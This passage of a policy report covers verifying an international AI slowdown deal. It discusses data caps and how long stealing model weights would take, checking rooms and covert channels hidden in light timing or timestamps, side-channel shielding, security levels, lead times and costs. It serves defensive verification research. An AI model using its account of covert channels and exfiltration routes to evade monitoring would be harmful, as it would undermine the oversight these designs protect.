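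The compartments would also have to apply to AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase could reveal one team's work to another, and they would ban assistants that run outside the facility at SL4. Companies where AI already writes most of the code would have to run a separate copy of the assistant inside each compartment.

### What a limit on outgoing data can do

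One advantage for the defender is that weights are large, and a company can limit how fast data leaves a building. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already includes such limits in its security measures for advanced models. A terabyte would take about 12 days to leave at Plan A's cap of one megabyte a second, and about 250 years at one kilobit (1,000 bits) a second.

| Outgoing speed | One-terabyte model | Ten-page description of a method (30 kilobytes) |
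|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 0.03 seconds |
| 5 kilobits a second | 50 years | 48 seconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years | 4 minutes |
| 1 bit a second | 250,000 years | Under 3 days |

No practical cap on the rate at which data leaves a data center would protect an idea. Even a cap of one bit a second, which would make the data center almost useless to outsiders, could let a ten-page description out over a long weekend. A researcher who remembers the method could also leak it without using the data connection.

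Stealing the weights would take 12 days only if the thief took over the whole channel. Plan A's bandwidth auction and public archive would make this conspicuous, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary reports. If the thief could use 1 percent of the channel unnoticed, the theft would take more than three years, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

But if ten research data centers held the same model and each had its own limit on outgoing data, a thief with access to all ten could send out a tenth of the file from each and finish in about 28 hours. The parties should therefore set one limit for each model and divide it among the sites that hold a copy.

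A cap on outgoing data is much less useful at an inference data center. The 100,000-chip site in Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-recording design would send out about 320 gigabits a second, fast enough for someone to copy out a one-terabyte model in 25 seconds. A cap low enough to protect the weights would also block most answers to customers, so the site has to show by replay that its outgoing data are answers.

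A cap on a research data center therefore only gives the defenders time to notice a theft of weights. Someone still has to examine what leaves during those 12 days, and guards have to stop people from carrying out disks. The building also must not have a faster exit that the cap doesn't cover, except the one Plan A needs for sending approved models to the inference data centers. The parties could open that exit only for models that both governments have approved, and have guards from both sides watch each transfer.

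### Checking records without taking them away

Inspectors need to be able to check weights, code and conversations without being able to copy them. Cankaya's design keeps the records in the prover's building and gives the verifier only hashes, which let it detect any later change to the records.

#### Capturing and judging

The devices that capture the evidence are separate from the ones that evaluate it. The network taps only copy and hash traffic. They contain simple, fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram, and they have no information about what the data mean. Each side records when a hash arrives. The taps don't send timestamps, because someone could hide a message in the last digits.

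The judging takes place in a checking room inside the prover's data center. The room is air-gapped, meaning its computers have no connection to outside networks apart from a few closely controlled links. Those computers run complicated software to replay computations and look for violations, so they are more vulnerable to hacking than a tap. But the parties can improve that software without touching the taps and then use it to reexamine old records, so anyone cheating today would have to guess what inspectors will be able to detect in five years.

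#### Devices that only one side trusts

Neither government would trust a computer that the other built, because chips can be sabotaged during manufacturing in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya reports that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

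The checking room would therefore contain at least three small groups of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same records and apply the same test, and an answer leaves the room only if they agree. A cheater could fake a result only by compromising all three in the same way, which is hard if they use different chips and software. If a government tried to steal data by making its own computers send something the others did not, the mismatch would keep that output from leaving the room.

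The replay needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check fully. Each group pairs them with a small, simple computer that its owner trusts. The small computer gives the AI chips the recorded input but withholds the recorded answer, so sabotaged chips can't just repeat what the prover claimed. It then compares the chips' answer with the recorded one.

The only parts both governments have to trust are simple physical ones, such as the enclosures, the one-way links and the glass splitters that copy the light in a fiber. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope. The parties could also keep spares, which either side could take to a laboratory at any time.

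#### Letting out only the answer

A dishonest device could hide a message in the brightness or timing of the light that carries its answer. The prover therefore converts the outgoing light to an electrical signal and sends it on as new light, at times the device can't control. The verifier's computer receives a copy and checks that the prover hasn't changed the answer.

Even a missing result can reveal information. If the verifier set its computer to disagree with the others, the missing result would reveal one bit to the verifier. The parties would have to agree on how many failures to accept before investigating.

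CIVET, an American system for inspecting nuclear warheads, is a precedent from arms control. It analyzes radiation readings with jointly developed software on simple hardware. Inspectors see only whether the object passed, because the readings could reveal the warhead's design.

AI inspectors could work in a similar way. Cankaya describes a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files but may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply reveals at most two bits, so a thousand replies reveal at most 250 bytes, which is far too little to steal a model. But ten replies can distinguish about a million possibilities (4¹⁰), so a government that chose its questions well could identify which known method a company was using. The parties would therefore need to agree on which questions could be asked, as well as how many.

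The verifier also has secrets to protect. If it showed the prover its tests for dangerous abilities, the prover could train a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend that governments keep parts of their tests secret. In a checking room, the verifier could submit a sealed test and the prover a sealed model, and only the result would come out. The strict limit on the size of the result would give the prover some assurance that the test wasn't a disguised attempt to steal the model.

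### A shared building for confidential work

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. It would run sensitive computations for both sides without letting either see the other's data. The data centers under inspection would produce seals on their records, using either confidential computing features in their chips or new devices on their networks. The party being inspected would later send those records to the neutral site, which would confirm that they matched the seals and check them against the rules.

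One shared site is easier to guard than a checking room in every data center, and Cankaya acknowledges that each additional room is another place where secrets could leak. But the records would have to be sent to the shared site, whereas with a room in the prover's own building, not even encrypted data leaves. The neutral site would also hold many of both countries' secrets in one place, so a single break-in could do great damage.

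The parties could combine the two by running routine replays in the prover's own buildings, where the weights already are, and using the neutral site for disputed cases and the verifier's most sensitive tests. In 2025, Harack and colleagues listed a plan for building such a site as research still to be done.

### Signals that equipment gives off

Taps and checking rooms work only if data can't get past them. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and sound and causes small changes in its power supply, all of which could carry information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes how a verifier could suppress these signals in an existing building.

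Metal enclosures around groups of racks would block most radio waves, and filters would remove signals from the power cables. The verifier would also broadcast noise inside the enclosures. Because it would know the noise pattern, it could subtract the noise from its sensor readings and detect hidden signals that their intended receiver could not. Inspectors would make unannounced visits to look for hidden transmitters.

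The survey's target is to limit leakage to a few kilobits a second, because eliminating it would cost far more. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. That speed is also far too slow for ordinary training across several racks.

The equipment for a unit of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percent of what the racks cost. A site with 100,000 chips, at 72 to a rack, would need about 174 units, for a total of about $6 million to $26 million. The racks themselves would be worth over $5 billion. The estimate assumes mass production and comes from a three-week study of a design that still needs a prototype.

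Guards and inspections cost extra. At $4 million a rack, destroying ten racks to look for hidden parts would cost $40 million, more than all the shielding. If 1 percent of the racks contained hidden parts, those ten would include at least one such rack only about 10 percent of the time. Inspectors should therefore check many racks quickly and take a few apart mainly as a deterrent.

The checking rooms need much stricter protection than the prover's racks. Around the racks, where the worry is secret training, a leak of 5 kilobits a second is tolerable. In a room with the verifier's computers and the prover's secrets, the same leak could give away a ten-page method in 48 seconds. Some existing enclosures, built to a US National Security Agency standard, reduce the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion. They would be hard to build around an entire data center, with all its cables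 and cooling, but more practical around a checking room, which may need only about three racks.

### Rules for people

None of this equipment stops someone from remembering what they have seen. The experts at RAND's workshop considered human spying the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets, including spying that exploits a careless remark at a conference. Many of the rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose therefore apply to employees:

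- At SL2, staff get security training, a protected way to report wrongdoing and a formal exit procedure when they leave.
- At SL3, the company screens new employees, watches for unusual behavior on its systems and bans personal devices for AI research.
- At SL4, staff report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. Guards screen them as they leave secure areas. They also have to take vacations, partly because wrongdoing may come to light when the usual person is away.
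- At SL5, staff need security clearances or something equivalent, can't work remotely and face further limits on travel. The company also provides living quarters on site.

The experts agreed that the strictest rules would be expensive and would slow research, but disagreed about whether they would be worth it. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or cost-effective.

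A slowdown deal would complicate some of these rules. At SL4, companies plant false information to trace leaks, for example by giving each team a slightly different version of a document. Inspectors who read those documents would be seeing false evidence. The parties could ban the practice or require companies to tell inspectors which documents are false. Isolation at SL5 could also silence whistleblowers, so employees would need a private way to reach inspectors from both governments.

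Inspectors need similar rules because they would see many of the same secrets. Cankaya suggests that the prover require inspection teams with diverse backgrounds, whose members watch one another. This would help prevent bribery and equipment theft, but it would not stop an inspector from going home and reporting an idea they remembered. Neither side could do much to prevent that under whole-lab inspection, where people read code and messages directly.

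A waiting period before people leave could reduce the damage, because many methods are valuable only for a while. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, someone who does no sensitive work for a year before leaving would take with them methods about a third as efficient as the newest ones. This wouldn't help with the occasional idea that stays valuable for a decade.

### What each disclosure regime would require

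The four disclosure regimes need the same protection for weights. They differ mainly in how the parties treat methods and the people who know them.

| Regime | Weights | Methods | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | SL5, including a cap on outgoing data | No protection | Free to talk and travel, but searched for storage devices |
| Filtered transparency | SL5 | Partial, roughly SL3 or SL4 | Vetting, exit checks and limits on publication |
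| Algorithmic security | SL5 | SL5 | Living on site without outside contact |
| No large-scale research | SL5 for existing models | Protection for unpublished methods that already exist | Fewer people with new secrets |

Plan A doesn't assign a security level to methods under filtered transparency. SL3 or SL4 is a reasonable match because researchers still go home. Even for algorithmic security, Plan A says only that the parties might reach SL5 for methods, which it considers incredibly difficult.

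Filtered transparency could protect weights very well. A 100-page report is about 300 kilobytes. If auditors released one every week and nothing else left the site, it would take more than 60,000 years to send out a one-terabyte model. Each report could still describe dozens of methods, so the auditors would have to judge what each sentence revealed.

Total research transparency would be much easier to secure, since the parties would not need compartments, travel limits or housing for researchers. They would still have to keep customers' logs of dangerous work out of the public database, so someone would have to decide what outsiders may see.

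### How secure are AI companies now?

The companies are probably well below SL5. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that in 2026 most leading developers may already be taking many of the measures for the lower levels. They think companies can probably start work on SL3 protection for their methods now, but might need help from national security agencies for SL4 and SL5.

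On RAND's scale, an SL3 company is ready for an attack by ten people with $1 million, while an SL5 company is ready for a top-priority state operation, which might involve 1,000 people and $1 billion. An SL3 company isn't ready even for the ordinary operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year.

AI may be widening the gap. Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. The budgets in RAND's table date from 2024, and since then AI agents have become able to do much of a skilled programmer's work. A million dollars probably buys a more capable attack now than it did then, so a company that has not improved its defenses may now rank lower on the scale.

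Nevo's essay proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical plan and a standard for that level, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies.

Poor security today weakens the objection that inspection would make theft easier. Cankaya wants a verification system to leave a data center no easier to steal from than before. That standard is fairly easy to meet at an SL3 company, where a foreign intelligence agency could probably get in anyway. At an SL5 site, every inspector and every added device could be a new weakness, so the equipment would have to be much more secure.

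But poor security also makes covert projects more dangerous, because a project that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. One Plan A author guessed that total transparency would lead to 10 percent leakage of weights, which looks optimistic for companies still at SL3.

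## How long would it take to set up?

Much of the equipment that would protect these secrets doesn't exist yet, and neither does much of the equipment for checking what data centers do. Governments that signed a deal in 2027 would have to start with inspectors, records and cameras, and add the rest as engineers finished it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which MIRI first published in November 2024, gives the most detailed estimates of the time needed to design a measure and put it into use. The table converts these estimates into dates, assuming that governments start work in January 2027. The figure for secure checking facilities is from Harack and colleagues, and the longer figure for new chips is from Petrie and Aarne.

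| Measure | Lead time | Ready, if work starts in January 2027 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, chip counts and inspectors on site | Under 1 year | During 2027 | Access to every declared site |
| Factory monitoring | Under 2 years | By the end of 2028 | Access to fewer than 20 chip plants, many of them in third countries |
| Limits on data flow | Under 1 year | During 2027 | Access to racks and network equipment, but not to code |
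| Taps and replay | 1 to 5 years | 2028 to 2032 | A replay cluster that both sides trust |
| Secure checking facilities | "A few years" | Around 2030 | Serious effort and new hardware |
| New chips with built-in features | 2 to 5 years for a first version, 4 to 8 to replace older hardware | 2029 to 2032, then 2031 to 2035 | Mass production, and designs that both sides trust |
| SL5 security | By January 2030 in Plan A's scenario | See below | Agreed guidelines and a working prototype |

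Two of these rows are approximations. MIRI's two-year figure is for monitoring the gates and perimeters of data centers, but a chip plant would need similar guards, cameras and scanners. The SL5 date comes from a story in which the two governments are confident by then that they can prevent the theft of model weights.

### What the estimates take for granted

MIRI assumes that governments everywhere respond as forcefully as the United States did after the September 11 attacks, and that with this much political will they can easily find the thousands of people needed to install everything. It calls these assumptions very optimistic and has low confidence in most of the figures.

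Replay is one of the measures that MIRI thinks fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by an optimistic count. If all 50 worked on nothing else, a project that needed the full 200 expert-years would take them four years. Several other measures would need the same people, so the later dates in the table are more realistic unless the field grows quickly.

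Chips with built-in features are also slow to deploy, because even after factories start making them, they take more than a year to become a large share of all chips in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a quicker route for one feature, location reporting. Engineers would fit existing chips with a sealed guarantee processor like the one in the FlexHEG design. Development might take one to two years, and mass production and installation another year. The processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so factories could produce it faster and experts could examine it more thoroughly.

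The low-tech measures could also take longer than they seem. Millions of AI chips already exist, and MIRI knows of no central record of where they are. Inspectors could visit the largest data centers within weeks of getting permission, but they would need much longer to check each country's declaration against years of sales records.

### Start now, or in a few years?

Choussat and Khoja would rely on inspectors instead of new technology. They expect that after a political shock, a government could quickly put inspectors into its own country's AI companies and then admit inspectors from the other side. They think this could be enough for many years of slowdown, which would leave ample time to develop better technology.

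They don't estimate how long recruiting the inspectors would take. Inspectors must be able to read code and messages in a foreign language, recognize a forbidden experiment, and pass a security check. Most people with the technical skills already work for AI companies, so the first teams would probably be small.

MIRI agrees that inspections could begin "almost immediately." But the March 2026 *Summary* of MIRI's report treats secure chips and shared replay equipment as still needing development, and warns that verification will be much less secure if nobody does this work in advance.

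Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, think governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version of their plan would need simple verification devices in data centers as well as the neutral data center they propose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that the confidential computing features in recent Nvidia chips already allow some checks on less sensitive work, on a limited scale. Checks on extremely sensitive work would first need serious investment in security.

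These positions conflict less than they seem to. Choussat and Khoja would let a rival's inspectors read a company's messages and code, and a government that accepts this can start very soon. The Oxford researchers want to check the same companies without exposing the companies' secrets, which takes new equipment. So the start date depends largely on how much each government will show the other. A frightened government would probably show more, so a crisis could bring the date forward without any technical progress.

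### What to allow in the meantime

After signing, until the secure system works, governments would have to decide what activity to permit when they can check only part of it. IFP expects a reliable deal reached today would need intrusive or aggressive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Intelligence agencies would probably also have to do much of the checking. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

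Plan A begins with the United States and China halting large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, while people keep using existing models. Cotra describes this stage of the scenario as a crude, rushed stopgap deal that the parties then develop into a mature system. A halt suits crude tools because any large experiment violates it, so inspectors don't have to judge whether the experiment is safe or what it is for.

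Under the plan, the two governments resume training larger models in January 2030. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, says the date isn't essential, because the governments could stay paused until they were confident that nobody could steal their model weights. They would eventually have to agree on whether such theft is possible.

Six months is much shorter than the lead times in the table. Engineers could perhaps install data-flow limits in that time, but they could not invent, test and mass-produce a replay system. A six-month halt is therefore plausible only if they do most of the development beforehand, in 2027 and 2028. If they started at the signing, the halt would have to last one to five years before replay was ready, going by MIRI's figures. A hidden project could keep working during the halt, and companies would press harder each year for permission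 to restart.

If inspectors couldn't yet tell what research chips were doing, governments could also switch off nine out of ten of them. MIRI lists cutting the power to a data center among the measures that could be ready within a year, since inspectors can easily check whether chips have electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that giving AI research a tenth as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would have taken six months would then take about three years. This would give engineers time to finish the better tools, but it would not prevent the explosion.

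Switching off chips wastes them, and companies would want to use them to serve customers instead. That would be reasonable once the data-flow limits were in place, so the chips could come back on in stages as inspectors finished fitting the limits at each site.

Scher and colleagues also don't expect governments to adopt all of MIRI's draft treaty immediately. They describe it as an end goal, and an appendix sets out stages that build up to it. Judging by MIRI's lead times, a chip registry and inspections would come first, data-flow limits within the first year, and replay and new chips later.

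The treaty's middle category, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, would be the hardest to enforce in the early stages. The smallest of these runs can finish within hours. Until replay was ready, either inspectors would have to read the code for each run or the parties would have to ban these runs.

### What a year's delay means

If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and most of 2025, a year's delay now allows as much progress as two years did then. Under other reasonable readings of the public benchmark scores, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 years. The estimate covers only Anthropic, but a deal would have to restrain the fastest company as well as the average one.

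IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling roughly every seven months. If an AI agent could handle eight-hour tasks when negotiations began, at that rate it could handle tasks of about 26 hours, or three working days, a year later. If the doubling time were halved to three and a half months, it could handle tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks. These figures only illustrate the effect of doubling the pace, because METR's finding doesn't translate directly into task lengths.

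Delay also gives the inspectors more work. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's sales figures, the number of chips to count would multiply by 2.5 each year. Limits negotiated at the start would lose much of their effect. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after a three-year setup a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to train today.

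The most important deadline, the full automation of AI research by AI, may come before most of the tools are ready. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that this will happen by the end of 2028. If he is right and governments start in January 2027, they could have declarations, inspectors, data-flow limits and perhaps factory monitoring by then. They would have replay only if it took less than two years, and MIRI allows one to five.

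About 50 people work in the field, so if a government waited a year to sign, the tools would improve modestly while the AI systems they are meant to check improved a lot. Waiting would make sense if hundreds of engineers were about to finish the tools. Inspectors could also start work without the tools, and their experience would help engineers decide what to build.

### What it would cost

Money is a smaller obstacle than time. Plan A, as cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. After that, verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

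The costs of the individual parts provide a rough check on that percentage. Cankaya estimates that taps on a data center's external traffic would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost. Taps on its internal traffic would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and engineers would probably have to add them in phases and record only random samples. The table applies these figures to a site with 100,000 chips, whose racks are worth about $5 billion, and adds the costs of shielding and storage from the earlier designs.

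| Item | Cost at a $5 billion site |
|---|---|
| Taps on outside traffic | Under $0.5 million |
| Taps on internal traffic | $10 million to $75 million |
| Shielding against hidden signals | $6 million to $26 million |
| Disks for a year of traffic records | About 22.5 million euros |
| Plan A's range for all verification | $5 million to $50 million |

An inference site with no backend network would not need the internal taps. The other three items would cost roughly $30 million to $50 million, near the top of Plan A's range, not counting a replay cluster or inspectors. A research data center needs its internal network, so it would also need the taps and could easily cost more than Plan A expects. Even a total of 3 percent would be small next to the value of the chips and would probably not decide whether a government signed.

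Leaving chips idle during a halt would cost more than the verification hardware. If $5 billion worth of chips with a useful life of five years sat idle for six months, their owner would lose about $500 million of their value, at least ten times Plan A's estimate for verifying the site. Spending more on verification in advance would therefore pay for itself if it shortened the halt by even a few weeks.

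### What could happen before a deal

IFP proposes that the US government and AI companies set up a consortium to develop verification technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, would lead it with industry. The consortium would decide which claims a verifier most needs to check, set target dates and pay technical teams.

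One of its first jobs would be to give those teams hardware. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Few university groups or startups can afford this, and companies are unlikely to let outsiders modify racks that serve customers. Tens of millions of dollars is about 1 percent of what Plan A expects the first verification hardware to cost, so a shared cluster would save time at little extra cost.

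IFP also suggests a competition that would simulate a deal between rivals. Each team would get a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt, run real AI work on it and agree on mock rules with the other teams. Teams could win prizes for breaking the rules without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken them. The competition would provide some of the adversarial testing that most current designs lack, and would show which methods fail before a government relies on them.

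The next step would be to build a complete data center that outsiders could verify, at a reasonable cost. Parts that work separately can fail when combined, for example if a memory wipe interrupts the records that a replay needs. IFP expects engineers to need a series of pilots, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat each one. It also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build prototypes. DARPA did similar work in the 1960s, when its Project Vela developed ways to check Soviet compliance with a partial ban on nuclear tests.

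Some of this work has started. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to break the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Both projects are small, but they provide a much better basis for estimating a schedule than designs on paper do.

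Governments could also prepare at home. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research. A domestic chip registry would give the United States a draft of its opening declaration and staff who knew how to check one, though China would still want to verify the declaration independently.

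Designing new data centers for inspection would also reduce the retrofitting needed later. Harack and colleagues argue that acting soon can lower the later costs of verification and the security concerns about it. Suppose that from January 2027, every new data center had to leave space for taps, power meters and a checking room. If the number of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 84 percent of the chips in use two years later would be in buildings designed for inspection, and engineers would have to retrofit only the rest.

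The US and China could begin some preparations together without committing to a slowdown. IFP wants them to use their existing dialogue to write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Each country could also install the same taps at one ordinary commercial site and let the other's engineers examine them. This would reveal few secrets and show how long it takes to get a device through both governments' security reviews, which no one can predict from the technical estimates.

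### Is three years realistic?

Friedman makes the strongest criticism of Plan A's schedule in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He objects that the scenario goes in about three years from immature prototypes to inspections in both countries, a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips and worldwide enforcement. He also points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work as not started or not on track, including physical inspection, protection against hidden signals and large-scale monitoring.

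He also doubts that either government could act this quickly, and he thinks Plan A assumes each has the other's strengths. In the United States, private companies own the data centers, Congress controls spending, courts hear property disputes and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. China can direct its companies more easily, but it has much less experience with independent audits or honest disclosure of work linked to its military.

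The objection is convincing for the secure system as a whole. Replay clusters, checking rooms and SL5 security all need engineering that few people are doing, and both governments would have to test the results before trusting them. AI agents could speed up design and programming, but they would help less with building factories, training guards or persuading a rival that a device has no hidden flaw. Each side would also have reason to distrust a device that the other's AI had designed.

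It is less convincing for the count of chips. Nearly all AI-relevant compute is in large data centers, and counting it requires access more than new technology. Three years should be enough for most of that work if both governments want it done. The remaining chips would be harder to count. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A's auditors cover at least 98.5 percent of chips, which could leave up to 1.5 percent uncounted. In a stock of 200 million, that would be 3 million chips, six times as many as the scenario's covert project has. Most of the uncounted chips would probably be in ordinary offices and universities, but inspectors would need time to confirm that.

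Plan A could also still work after a late start, since the governments can extend the halt. But Friedman's political argument applies to a long halt too. A president who agreed to stop large-scale research for six months might face an election, a lawsuit or a recession before the engineers had finished. The governments could avoid some of these risks by letting research restart under intrusive inspection, as Choussat and Khoja propose, and replacing inspectors with equipment as it became available.

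Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. He would also include outside help in settling disputes, and laws that could survive a change of leaders. He treats Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. This is a more believable way to build institutions, and many of its first steps match the preparations IFP recommends, but it is slow. If it took six years and METR's pace continued, AI would advance as much in that time as it would have in twelve years at the earlier rate, and most of the research would still be unrestricted for much of that period.

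Other countries could slow down either approach. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union among those with their own interests, and expects them to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits. Washington and Beijing could start inspecting each other's data centers without these countries, but they could not finish counting new chips until Taiwan and South Korea let inspectors into the plants that make most of the processors and memory.
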